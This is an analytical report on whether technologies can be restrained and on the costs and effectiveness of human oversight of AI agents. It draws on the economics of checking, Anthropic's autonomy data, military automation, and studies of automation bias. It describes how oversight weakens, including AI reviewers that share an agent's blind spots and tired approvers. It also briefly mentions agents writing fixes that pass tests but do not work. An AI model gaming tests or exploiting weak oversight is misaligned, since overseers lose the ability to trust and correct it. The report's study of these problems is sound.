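Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Exported mass-market software could generally use keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search within days. Each further bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2<sup>88</sup> times as long to search, far longer than any computer could manage.

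In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption. Users copied it over the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charging him. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials retrieve the keys with a warrant, and few people wanted to buy it.

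Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, but the government did not lift most of the export limits until 2000. The limits failed against individuals who had a copy of PGP, but they worked for years against companies with a product to sell. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with strong encryption at home and offered a 40-bit version abroad. It complied because it had an address, a bank account and a great deal to lose.

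The US government's attempt to keep strong encryption from foreigners worked rather badly. Many web servers went on accepting the weak keys it had required for exports long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. This security hole affected Americans as well as foreigners.

Encryption was hard to restrain because the mathematics was public, any computer could run the program, and copies were free. Inspectors could not find it in satellite photographs. Banks and online shops also needed it immediately because they had no other safe way to take card payments over the internet.

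### Cloning and edited embryos

In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Thirty years later, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned child.

Barnett and colleagues' explanation is persuasive. A government that cloned its best physicist today would wait about 25 years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might choose another career. Failures in animal cloning also made human cloning look dangerous for mother and child, and most couples who need help having a baby can use ordinary fertility treatment. People have given up little by resisting human cloning, so their restraint is weak evidence that they could resist a technology they badly wanted.

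Germline editing is a better test. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on to its own children, and some parents would want it to spare their family a serious disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

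One determined person was therefore enough to break the rule, and the authorities learned of it only after the girls were born. But his violation could not spread by itself, whereas PGP reached thousands of people without further work by its author. Anyone who wanted to repeat the violation needed eggs, a skilled laboratory and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and then had to wait nine months for a single result. Parents who wanted to avoid a known genetic disease could usually have a clinic screen several embryos and choose a healthy one instead.

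### Temptations that people resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for further cases where somebody could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harm to others or for ethical reasons.

The most striking example of restraint is that no country has tried to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, climate scientists treated publishing about the idea as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, broke the taboo, and in 2009 more than 50 appeared. Outdoor experiments have been easier to stop. Researchers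 attempted two after 2010, and opposition from environmental groups and other scientists helped to prevent both. Governments are unwilling to act without such experiments, so a few activists can hold up the whole technology by blocking a small trial.

Covid vaccines are another case. Researchers could have tested them faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran such a trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains this partly by regulators' incentives, since they take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

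Substitutes made nuclear power, the third case, easier to give up, but coal and gas looked like good substitutes partly because nuclear power had already been restrained. At first, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. The reverse happened with solar power, which became cheaper and more attractive as more of it was built. A government that acts early can therefore change how attractive a technology later becomes. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to improve a model without deploying it widely.

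AI Impacts says the biggest weakness of its evidence is that the gains from the restrained technologies would mostly have gone to the public. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone. An earlier vaccine would have saved lives without necessarily earning its maker much more money. AI companies expect to collect a good part of the value themselves, so they have a stronger incentive to go ahead.

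The cases are also selected by outcome. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gathers apparent successes of restraint, while Barnett and colleagues gather failures. The AI Impacts collection also lists cases the group has not investigated, from airships to the use of nuclear explosives in construction. Nobody can calculate from either collection how often restraint works, but the cases help explain why it worked in some places and not in others.

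### How AI agents compare

Five conditions largely explain why plutonium has been easier to restrain than PGP. In the table, "yes" means the condition holds and makes restraint easier. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption | Human cloning | Training a leading AI model | Running a copied AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input is scarce | Yes: fissile material | No: any computer will do | Partly: eggs and skilled clinics | Yes: a huge stock of advanced chips | Mostly no: a rented server may be enough |
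| Violations are visible | Mostly: reactors, plants, tests | No | Partly: a clinic can keep a secret | Partly: the building is visible, its use is not | No for individuals, mostly yes for regulated firms |
| Copying is expensive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until someone publishes or steals the model | No |
| A good substitute exists | Partly: an ally's protection | No | Yes: fertility treatment | Partly: older models, specialised tools | Partly: the same model with a person approving its actions |
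| The advantage comes slowly | No | No | Yes | No | Varies: fast in programming, slow in hospitals |

Training a leading model is more like making plutonium than copying PGP, because it takes an enormous data centre that few organisations can afford. But inspectors would find training harder to police than a reactor, because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI model may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. The cost barrier may not last either. The price of computing keeps falling, and in a few years a much smaller company may be able to train a model that only a giant company can train today.

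Stopping people from running copied agents looks more like restricting encryption software, such as PGP, than like controlling nuclear weapons. A developer that publishes an open-weight model still has it, as does everyone who downloads it, whereas a country that gives away a bomb has one fewer. This is one reason to doubt the nuclear comparison, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it is harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology. The comparison with PGP is imperfect, because a capable agent needs far more computing power than an email program and uses more with every step. One person can run a few agents unnoticed, but running a million requires buying or renting a great many machines.

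The difference between training and copying makes timing important. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation, when the designs and skills already exist and people know what the technology is good for. A limit on training can delay a more capable agent, but it can't stop people from copying that agent's model once somebody has published it.

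Officials can enforce a rule on how firms use agents without finding every copy of a model. If a bank lets a forbidden agent approve mortgages, its customers, auditors and former employees might report it, and the bank, like Netscape, has a lot to lose.

How much restraint is enough depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one. If one very powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, even restraint as successful as nuclear non-proliferation would be inadequate. But a ban on autonomous mortgage agents could still work even if a few lenders broke it.

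## Is it becoming costlier to keep people in decisions?

A rule that a person must approve every mortgage is easy to keep when the approval adds little to the price of a loan. People who expect agents to spread regardless often assume that such approvals become more expensive every year. That is true of some costs and false of others. Keeping a person in the loop can cost a firm money in four ways:

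| Cost | What the firm loses | What happens as agents get cheaper and better |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's pay | Wages for the time spent checking | Stays about the same per check, but becomes a larger share of the total |
| Delay | Whatever the wait costs the firm or its customer | Takes the same number of minutes; costs more only if rivals act faster |
| Output forgone | Work the agent could have finished if nobody had to approve it | Rises, if customers want the extra work |
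| Lost accuracy | Cases in which the person overrules a correct answer | Rises from nothing once the system is better than the person |

The reviewer's pay is the easiest cost to measure. Cheaper software does not make an accountant's hour more expensive, though other things could, such as a shortage of experienced accountants. A firm whose agents do ten times as many jobs will also pay for ten times as many checks.

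The delay from keeping a person in a decision becomes more harmful only if somebody else can use the time, as in high-frequency trading. A family that has waited three weeks for a mortgage will not notice if human review adds ten minutes.

By contrast, the output a firm forgoes by having people review an agent's work can grow quickly. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes for each job can check 24 in an eight-hour day. That is enough if the agent can finish only 24 jobs a day, but if it can finish 1,000, the firm must hire 41 more reviewers or leave 976 jobs undone.

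Programming provides some evidence that keeping people in decisions reduces output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting in which software reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program. The teams that switched may have been busier to begin with, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value.

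### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent prepares a customs declaration for $2, and a reviewer who earns $50 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it. The check costs $16.67, or 89% of the total. If the agent's price falls to $0.20, the check still costs $16.67 but makes up 99% of the total.

Whether the check is worth that much depends on the errors it prevents. Say a fraction *p* of declarations contain a serious error, the reviewer catches a fraction *q* of those, and each error costs *L*. The check then prevents an average loss of *pqL* per declaration. If the check costs *c*, it pays for itself when

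*L* > *c* / (*pq*)

If 2% of declarations contain errors and a reviewer catches half of those errors, the review saves money only if an error costs more than $1,667. If the agent improves and the error rate falls to 0.2%, that threshold rises to $16,670.

The formula doesn't include the agent's price, so a firm that was right to check a $2 declaration is still right to check a 20-cent one, as long as errors are as common and as expensive as before. Reliability is a much better reason to remove the reviewer, but measuring it takes a lot of checking. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who catches half the errors will find about one error in every 1,000 declarations.

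A lower price can also create new work. A small importer might pay $1 to have an agent look for a cheaper tariff code for each parcel, but not $17. Nobody did this job before, so nobody was reviewing it. Unchecked work can therefore grow quickly even if every existing reviewer keeps their job.

### A model of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the ability to check work, rather than intelligence, will limit what an economy can safely get from agents. They place the economy's tasks on a line, numbered *i* from 0 to 1, and compare two costs for each.

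The cost to automate a task is

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *H*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*K*<sub>C</sub> × (*A* + *K*<sub>IP</sub>))

*H*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how complicated the task is, *K*<sub>C</sub> is the available computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *K*<sub>IP</sub> is private knowledge, such as a firm's own records. If computing power doubles, the cost halves.

The cost to verify the result is

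*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w*(*S*<sub>nm</sub>) × *t*<sub>fb</sub>(*i*) / *S*<sub>nm</sub>

Here *t*<sub>fb</sub> is how long it takes to learn the outcome. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a young company may wait years. *S*<sub>nm</sub> is the reviewer's experience, which helps them predict the outcome without waiting, and *w* is their wage, which depends on that experience.

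An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage *w*. Checking a task is affordable when it costs less than the budget *B*, the most anyone will pay to verify it. In the formulas below, *I* equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so each integral gives a share of all tasks.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m*<sub>A</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *I*(*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) < *w*) d*i* | Share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people |
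| *m*<sub>H</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *I*(*c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) < *B*) d*i* | Share of tasks that people can afford to check |
| *s*<sub>v</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *I*(*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) < *w* and *c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) < *B*) d*i* | Share of tasks that meet both conditions |
| Δ*m* = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub> | The "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people can check |

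The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones, to which Catalini and colleagues give these names:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents do it more cheaply** | Safe Industrial Zone, such as copying invoices into accounts whose totals must match | Runaway Risk Zone, such as drafting a 30-year pension plan |
| **People do it more cheaply** | Human Artisan Zone, such as mending a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade |

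Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks. Agents do four of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check six, but only three tasks are in both groups. The gap is negative (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2), even though one task in ten is in the Runaway Risk Zone because agents do it more cheaply and people can't afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues recognise that a negative gap can hide such tasks, and measure the zone as *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>v</sub>, the share of tasks agents do more cheaply minus the share that people can also afford to check. If computing power grows until agents do nine tasks more cheaply, including all six that people can check, the gap and the share of tasks in the zone both become 0.3.

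### Why a firm might skip a worthwhile check

Firms will still use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone if the savings are theirs and most of the damage falls on someone else. Catalini and colleagues write the damage as

*X*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*<sub>v</sub>)*L*<sub>a</sub>

where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of work agents do and *τ* is how closely they follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. In this formula *s*<sub>v</sub> means the checked share of the agents' work, not of all tasks. If agents do 1,000 jobs, *τ* is 0.98 and people check 60% of the work, the damage equals eight jobs that are both wrong and unchecked.

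A firm chooses its checking budget to minimise its spending on checks plus *ℓX*<sub>A</sub>, where *ℓ* is the amount it pays for each unit of damage. When *ℓ* is close to zero, the firm checks as little as it can.

Suppose, for example, that a serious error by the customs agent costs $2,000, of which the firm pays $400 and its customers pay $1,600. If errors occur in 2% of declarations and the reviewer catches half, each check prevents an average loss of $20. The check costs $16.67, so it is worth doing. But the firm would bear only $4 of that $20 loss, so it saves $12.67 by skipping the check, while its customers lose $16. Making the firm liable for the whole loss would reverse its decision.

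This part of the argument is ordinary economics and would apply equally to a careless human clerk. Agents make the problem bigger because one firm can run so many of them.

### What the model assumes

The prediction that agents will eventually do every task more cheaply follows from the first equation. The equation divides by computing power, so any task's cost falls towards zero if computing power grows without limit, however complicated the task is. But a task might never become that cheap if it needs data nobody has collected, or if the customer insists on a human.

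The formula for the cost of checking is more doubtful. It multiplies the reviewer's wage by the time it takes to learn whether a decision was right, as though a bank had to pay a loan officer for the five years it might take a borrower to default. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody is responsible for the loan throughout that time, and that bearing this risk is part of the cost of checking. That is reasonable, but a bank can bear the risk by setting money aside or buying insurance, and the cost of either depends on the likely loss, not the loan officer's salary. The formula therefore probably overstates the cost of checking decisions whose results take a long time to appear, which make up much of the Runaway Risk Zone.

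It is also unclear whether a loss of experience would make checks more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect reviewers' experience to decline as agents take over the routine work that trains juniors. Under their formula, this makes checks more expensive if wages stay fixed. Elsewhere they suppose that wages rise faster than experience. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, a reviewer with four times the experience earns eight times as much and costs twice as much per check. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper. The direction depends on how wages respond to experience, which Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure.

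Catalini and colleagues do not fit these equations to data, and their graphs of agents outpacing reviewers use illustrative numbers. They cite research showing that demand for junior workers has declined in occupations exposed to AI, which fits their account of how experience is lost but does not measure the cost of checking. They also cite past failures of automated decisions, such as Zillow's house-buying business, which closed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. Zillow lost its own money and stopped, so the case supports the claim that checking is difficult more than the claim that firms profit by harming others.

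The model is most useful as a list of things to measure. To tell whether a task is moving into the Runaway Risk Zone, a researcher would need the agent's error rate, the time a competent person takes to check its work, and the share of the damage the firm pays for.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few studies of how much freedom people give agents. It combines records from Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or sending a message. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records rather than read them themselves.

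A Claude Code run ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. Among the longest runs (the 99.9th percentile, or the top one in a thousand), the time rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users arrived. The median stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the increase was confined to a small number of ambitious tasks.

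The longest runs grew steadily longer, without a jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent with more, and that existing models could work with more autonomy than people gave them.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

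This pattern is consistent with approvals becoming more burdensome as agents do more, but it doesn't prove it. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have found the setting that turns this off. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while more sceptical users stopped using it. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

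The tool calls from other companies' agents show a similar pattern. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Those are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving people when they did not. Step-by-step approval is hardest to keep up on long, complicated work, where mistakes could also be hardest to find.

In its later study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take roughly ten minutes, while most turns last less than a minute. People can run a program to see whether it works, so they don't need to read every word. If they did, checking the work would take them far longer than it took the agent to do it.

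Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, but it sells the agent, and such a rule would make its product less attractive. The study also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that people may be slower to give up approvals in law, medicine or finance.

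### When the system is more accurate than the person

Requiring approval has another drawback if the reviewer makes the answer worse. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

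The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that the study used 304 hard cases and that physicians without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% right. Access to these references therefore made a considerable difference. The physicians were also generalists, whereas hospitals would usually give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

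The study compared the system with doctors working without it. The results are strong evidence that a general physician should not ignore such a system on a hard case, but they don't settle whether a doctor should be allowed to overrule it, because that depends on which is right when they disagree.

Suppose the system gets 83 of 100 hard cases right, and a doctor reviews its answers and overrules ten of them. If the doctor is right in two of those ten cases and the system in six, with both wrong in the other two, correct diagnoses fall from 83 to 79. If the doctor is right in six and the system in two, they rise to 87. A doctor who is much less accurate than the system overall can still improve the result by noticing a few mistakes it tends to make, such as misreading a patient who leaves something out.

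Overruling a system can still become riskier as the system improves. A doctor checking a system that gets 83 of 100 cases right has 17 mistakes to find, but only two if the system gets 98 right. Nearly every disagreement then risks replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The same happened in advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, once programs became much stronger than their human partners.

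### War, where delay costs most

A missile that flies just above the waves at 900 metres a second might appear over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away, giving the crew about 28 seconds before it hits. If a person needs 15 seconds to understand the alarm and approve a shot, more than half of that time is gone, and several missiles at once could leave no time.

Navies accepted this argument long ago. The American Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic, and there are few civilians on the open sea around a warship. But defences built for speed still make terrible mistakes. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a returning British jet for an enemy missile. Its crew had very little time to decide and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

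Jamming and the volume of targets, as well as speed, can push militaries to reduce human involvement. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack, because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator. The operator has usually picked the target by then. In Gaza, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, the magazine *+972* reported in 2024. The Israeli army disputed the report. If the report is accurate, the officers were rushed because their commanders wanted more targets than they could examine carefully, not because an attack was imminent, and more careful review would have meant approving fewer targets.

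Armies can also create the urgency to which they then respond. If one side automates its attacks, the other has less time to defend itself and more reason to automate its defences. Catalini and colleagues represent this kind of rivalry between countries, though not weapons specifically, by giving country *i* a security level of

*U*<sub>*i*</sub> = *m*<sub>A,*i*</sub> − *ψm*<sub>A,*j*</sub>

where *m*<sub>A</sub> is each country's AI capability and *ψ* is how much country *i* suffers from its rival's. They conclude that both countries will sacrifice safety for speed whenever *ψ* is above zero.

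That conclusion follows from the formula, which has no term for accidents, so a country always gains by increasing its own capability. A commander who expects an autonomous weapon to hit his own troops or start a war by mistake has a reason for restraint that the formula omits. Under the formula, the race also leaves both countries worse off only if *ψ* is above 1. If *ψ* is 1.5 and both countries go from a capability of 0.5 to 0.9, their security falls from −0.25 to −0.45. If *ψ* is 0.5, the same increase makes both more secure.

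Governments have shown some of that restraint with nuclear weapons, despite the short warning time before a missile strike. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Delay is valuable here because it gives officials time to discover that a warning is false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite alert of an American attack was a malfunction.

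The rules are looser for other weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

International talks on a stricter rule have gone on for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Members of that treaty decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked countries to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to five in favour of moving towards negotiations,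 but the United States and Russia voted against. At the end of November 2026, no treaty in force specifically required human control over autonomous weapons.

### Slow decisions and cheaper checks

Few decisions are as urgent as those in missile defence. A company choosing a supplier, a university admitting students or a council approving a building can usually wait an hour for a person to look at the file. In these cases speed is a weak argument against human review, and the reviewer's pay and the lost output matter more.

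Firms can reduce the time people spend on approvals by asking for them less often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs two minutes to approve each one. Approving all of them would take about 33 hours, while approving only the eight irreversible ones would take 16 minutes. The estimate is rough because Claude judged each action in isolation. Some reversible mistakes also do lasting harm if nobody notices them in time, as when a file is wrongly deleted and its backup expires.

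AI can also do some of the checking. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was testing its own product. But Catalini and colleagues expect an AI reviewer to share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, so that a firm's measured safety improves while its actual safety gets worse.

In the customs example, suppose an AI reviewer costs ten cents and catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, it reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.2%. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, it catches only 45% of the total, and 1.1% of declarations still contain an error. Even then, the AI reviewer is almost as good as the human reviewer who catches half, for less than a hundredth of the price.

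If the firm believed the lower figure of 0.2%, it would add a human check only where an error costs more than $16,670. At the true rate of 1.1%, a human who catches half of the remaining errors is worth paying for once an error costs about $3,030. The firm would therefore wrongly skip the check wherever an error costs between $3,030 and $16,670. It could find the true rate by having people check a random sample of declarations, including ones that the AI reviewer passed.

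A firm can also use AI to choose which declarations a person checks. Suppose the software flags the riskiest 5%, and these contain 60% of the errors. A person checks only those and again catches half of the errors in them. Checking then costs an average of $0.93 per declaration, including $0.10 for the software, instead of $16.67, and it pays for itself once an error costs about $156. The firm catches 30% of all errors rather than 50%, but it can afford to check many declarations that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

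How far such methods can go depends on whether checking a job is easier than doing it. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which can be very hard to find but much easier to check. They also mention protein-folding predictions, a less convincing example because confirming a protein's shape may take months in a laboratory. Programmers can run tests in seconds, but a judge who wants to know whether an agent has summarised 4,000 pages of evidence fairly may have to read much of it.

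## Does human oversight work, and which decisions should stay with people?

In the customs example, the reviewer catches half of an agent's serious errors. If real reviewers catch only a tenth, an error has to cost five times as much before the check pays for itself, and a law requiring the check protects people much less than it appears to. Psychologists were measuring how well people supervise machines decades before AI agents went on sale, and many of their results are discouraging.

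### How supervising a machine can make people worse at it

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a process because human operators make mistakes, but they leave the operators whatever they could not automate, which usually includes noticing that the machine has failed and taking over. Operators who rarely run the process themselves get worse at it, and then have to run it in an emergency. She also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not reliably watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

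In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled an otherwise working aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents have a similar effect on the people who supervise them: "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that the user of an agent has to do her own work, judge each request for permission and keep track of a changing plan, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it.

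Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects experts as well as beginners. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%.

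Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop examining them. Some of the best measurements come from medicine, where software has shown doctors warnings for decades. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each extra reminder in an appointment made them 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Tired doctors get rid of a warning by ignoring it, but tired users of an agent probably get rid of a request by clicking "yes", because the agent will not continue until they do.

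People can also lose the skill they need to judge the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the colon. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

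Mitchell and colleagues worry that poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether they approve the result. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training can push a model towards confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next tired user even less likely to look closely. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

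Some of their other evidence is weaker than the medical studies. They cite reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which is a different activity from supervising an agent, and online posts by people who found checking AI output tedious. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it works. That distinction is fair, but people may still learn which of an agent's actions deserve attention, as experienced users of Claude Code seem to have done when they approved less and interrupted more.

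### Can people find an agent's mistakes?

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better by itself. This shortfall averaged a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results usually vary). It occurred mainly when the task was to make a decision, such as whether a review was fake. When the task was to create something, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone.

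Their most useful finding is that adding AI usually improved the result when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better, as in advanced chess.

Most of those experiments asked people to judge a single answer. People who use an agent may also have to check the steps it took, and newer studies examine how well they do that. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, logs every action with screenshots and asks permission before irreversible steps.

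In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. A search for tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten attempts, and a pizza order went wrong in one of nine. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed the log, although the basket on the screen held only two.

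The researchers then compared ways to present the agent's work. A flowchart of its steps helped people least. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them most, so the researchers built a new display around that idea and tested it, again with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

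With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The higher confidence is still a warning to companies that plan to solve the problem with better screens. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably, but a reasonable approach is poor evidence that every step worked.

Professional programmers face the same difficulty with more at stake. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent did anything, by restricting what it could access and working out a plan with it. They then watched it run and reviewed the result.

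The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That is sensible for a prototype nobody depends on but riskier for a payment system, because agents sometimes write fixes that pass the tests and still do not work. Seventeen interviews can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through.

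### Which remedies have researchers tested?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collect and propose more than 20 ways to support the people who oversee agents. They don't test them on agents, but evidence for a few exists elsewhere.

The simplest fix is to ask for approval less often, which saves reviewers' time and may also keep them attentive. An agent might finish a unit of work and show all its changes together, while ordinary software checks anything that needs no judgement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example from the Chinese company Tencent. Its coding agent can read files without asking but needs permission to change them or run commands, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. The clinicians who tired of reminders are indirect evidence for asking less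 often. But the approach can fail if the agent saves up so many changes that nobody reads them.

Another remedy is to make users pause and answer a question about the agent's work before accepting it. Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to imagine what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

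People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who imagined a change accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. A second analysis, which adjusted for participants' traits, suggests the opposite. It also shows people doing better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, contrary to the raw results, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. The experiment suggests that the wording of a pause matters, but it is weak evidence that pausing is better than not pausing.

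People are also poor judges of which pauses help them. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce errors. In earlier research that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the prompts that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that frustrated people most. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer satisfaction may therefore choose one that works poorly.

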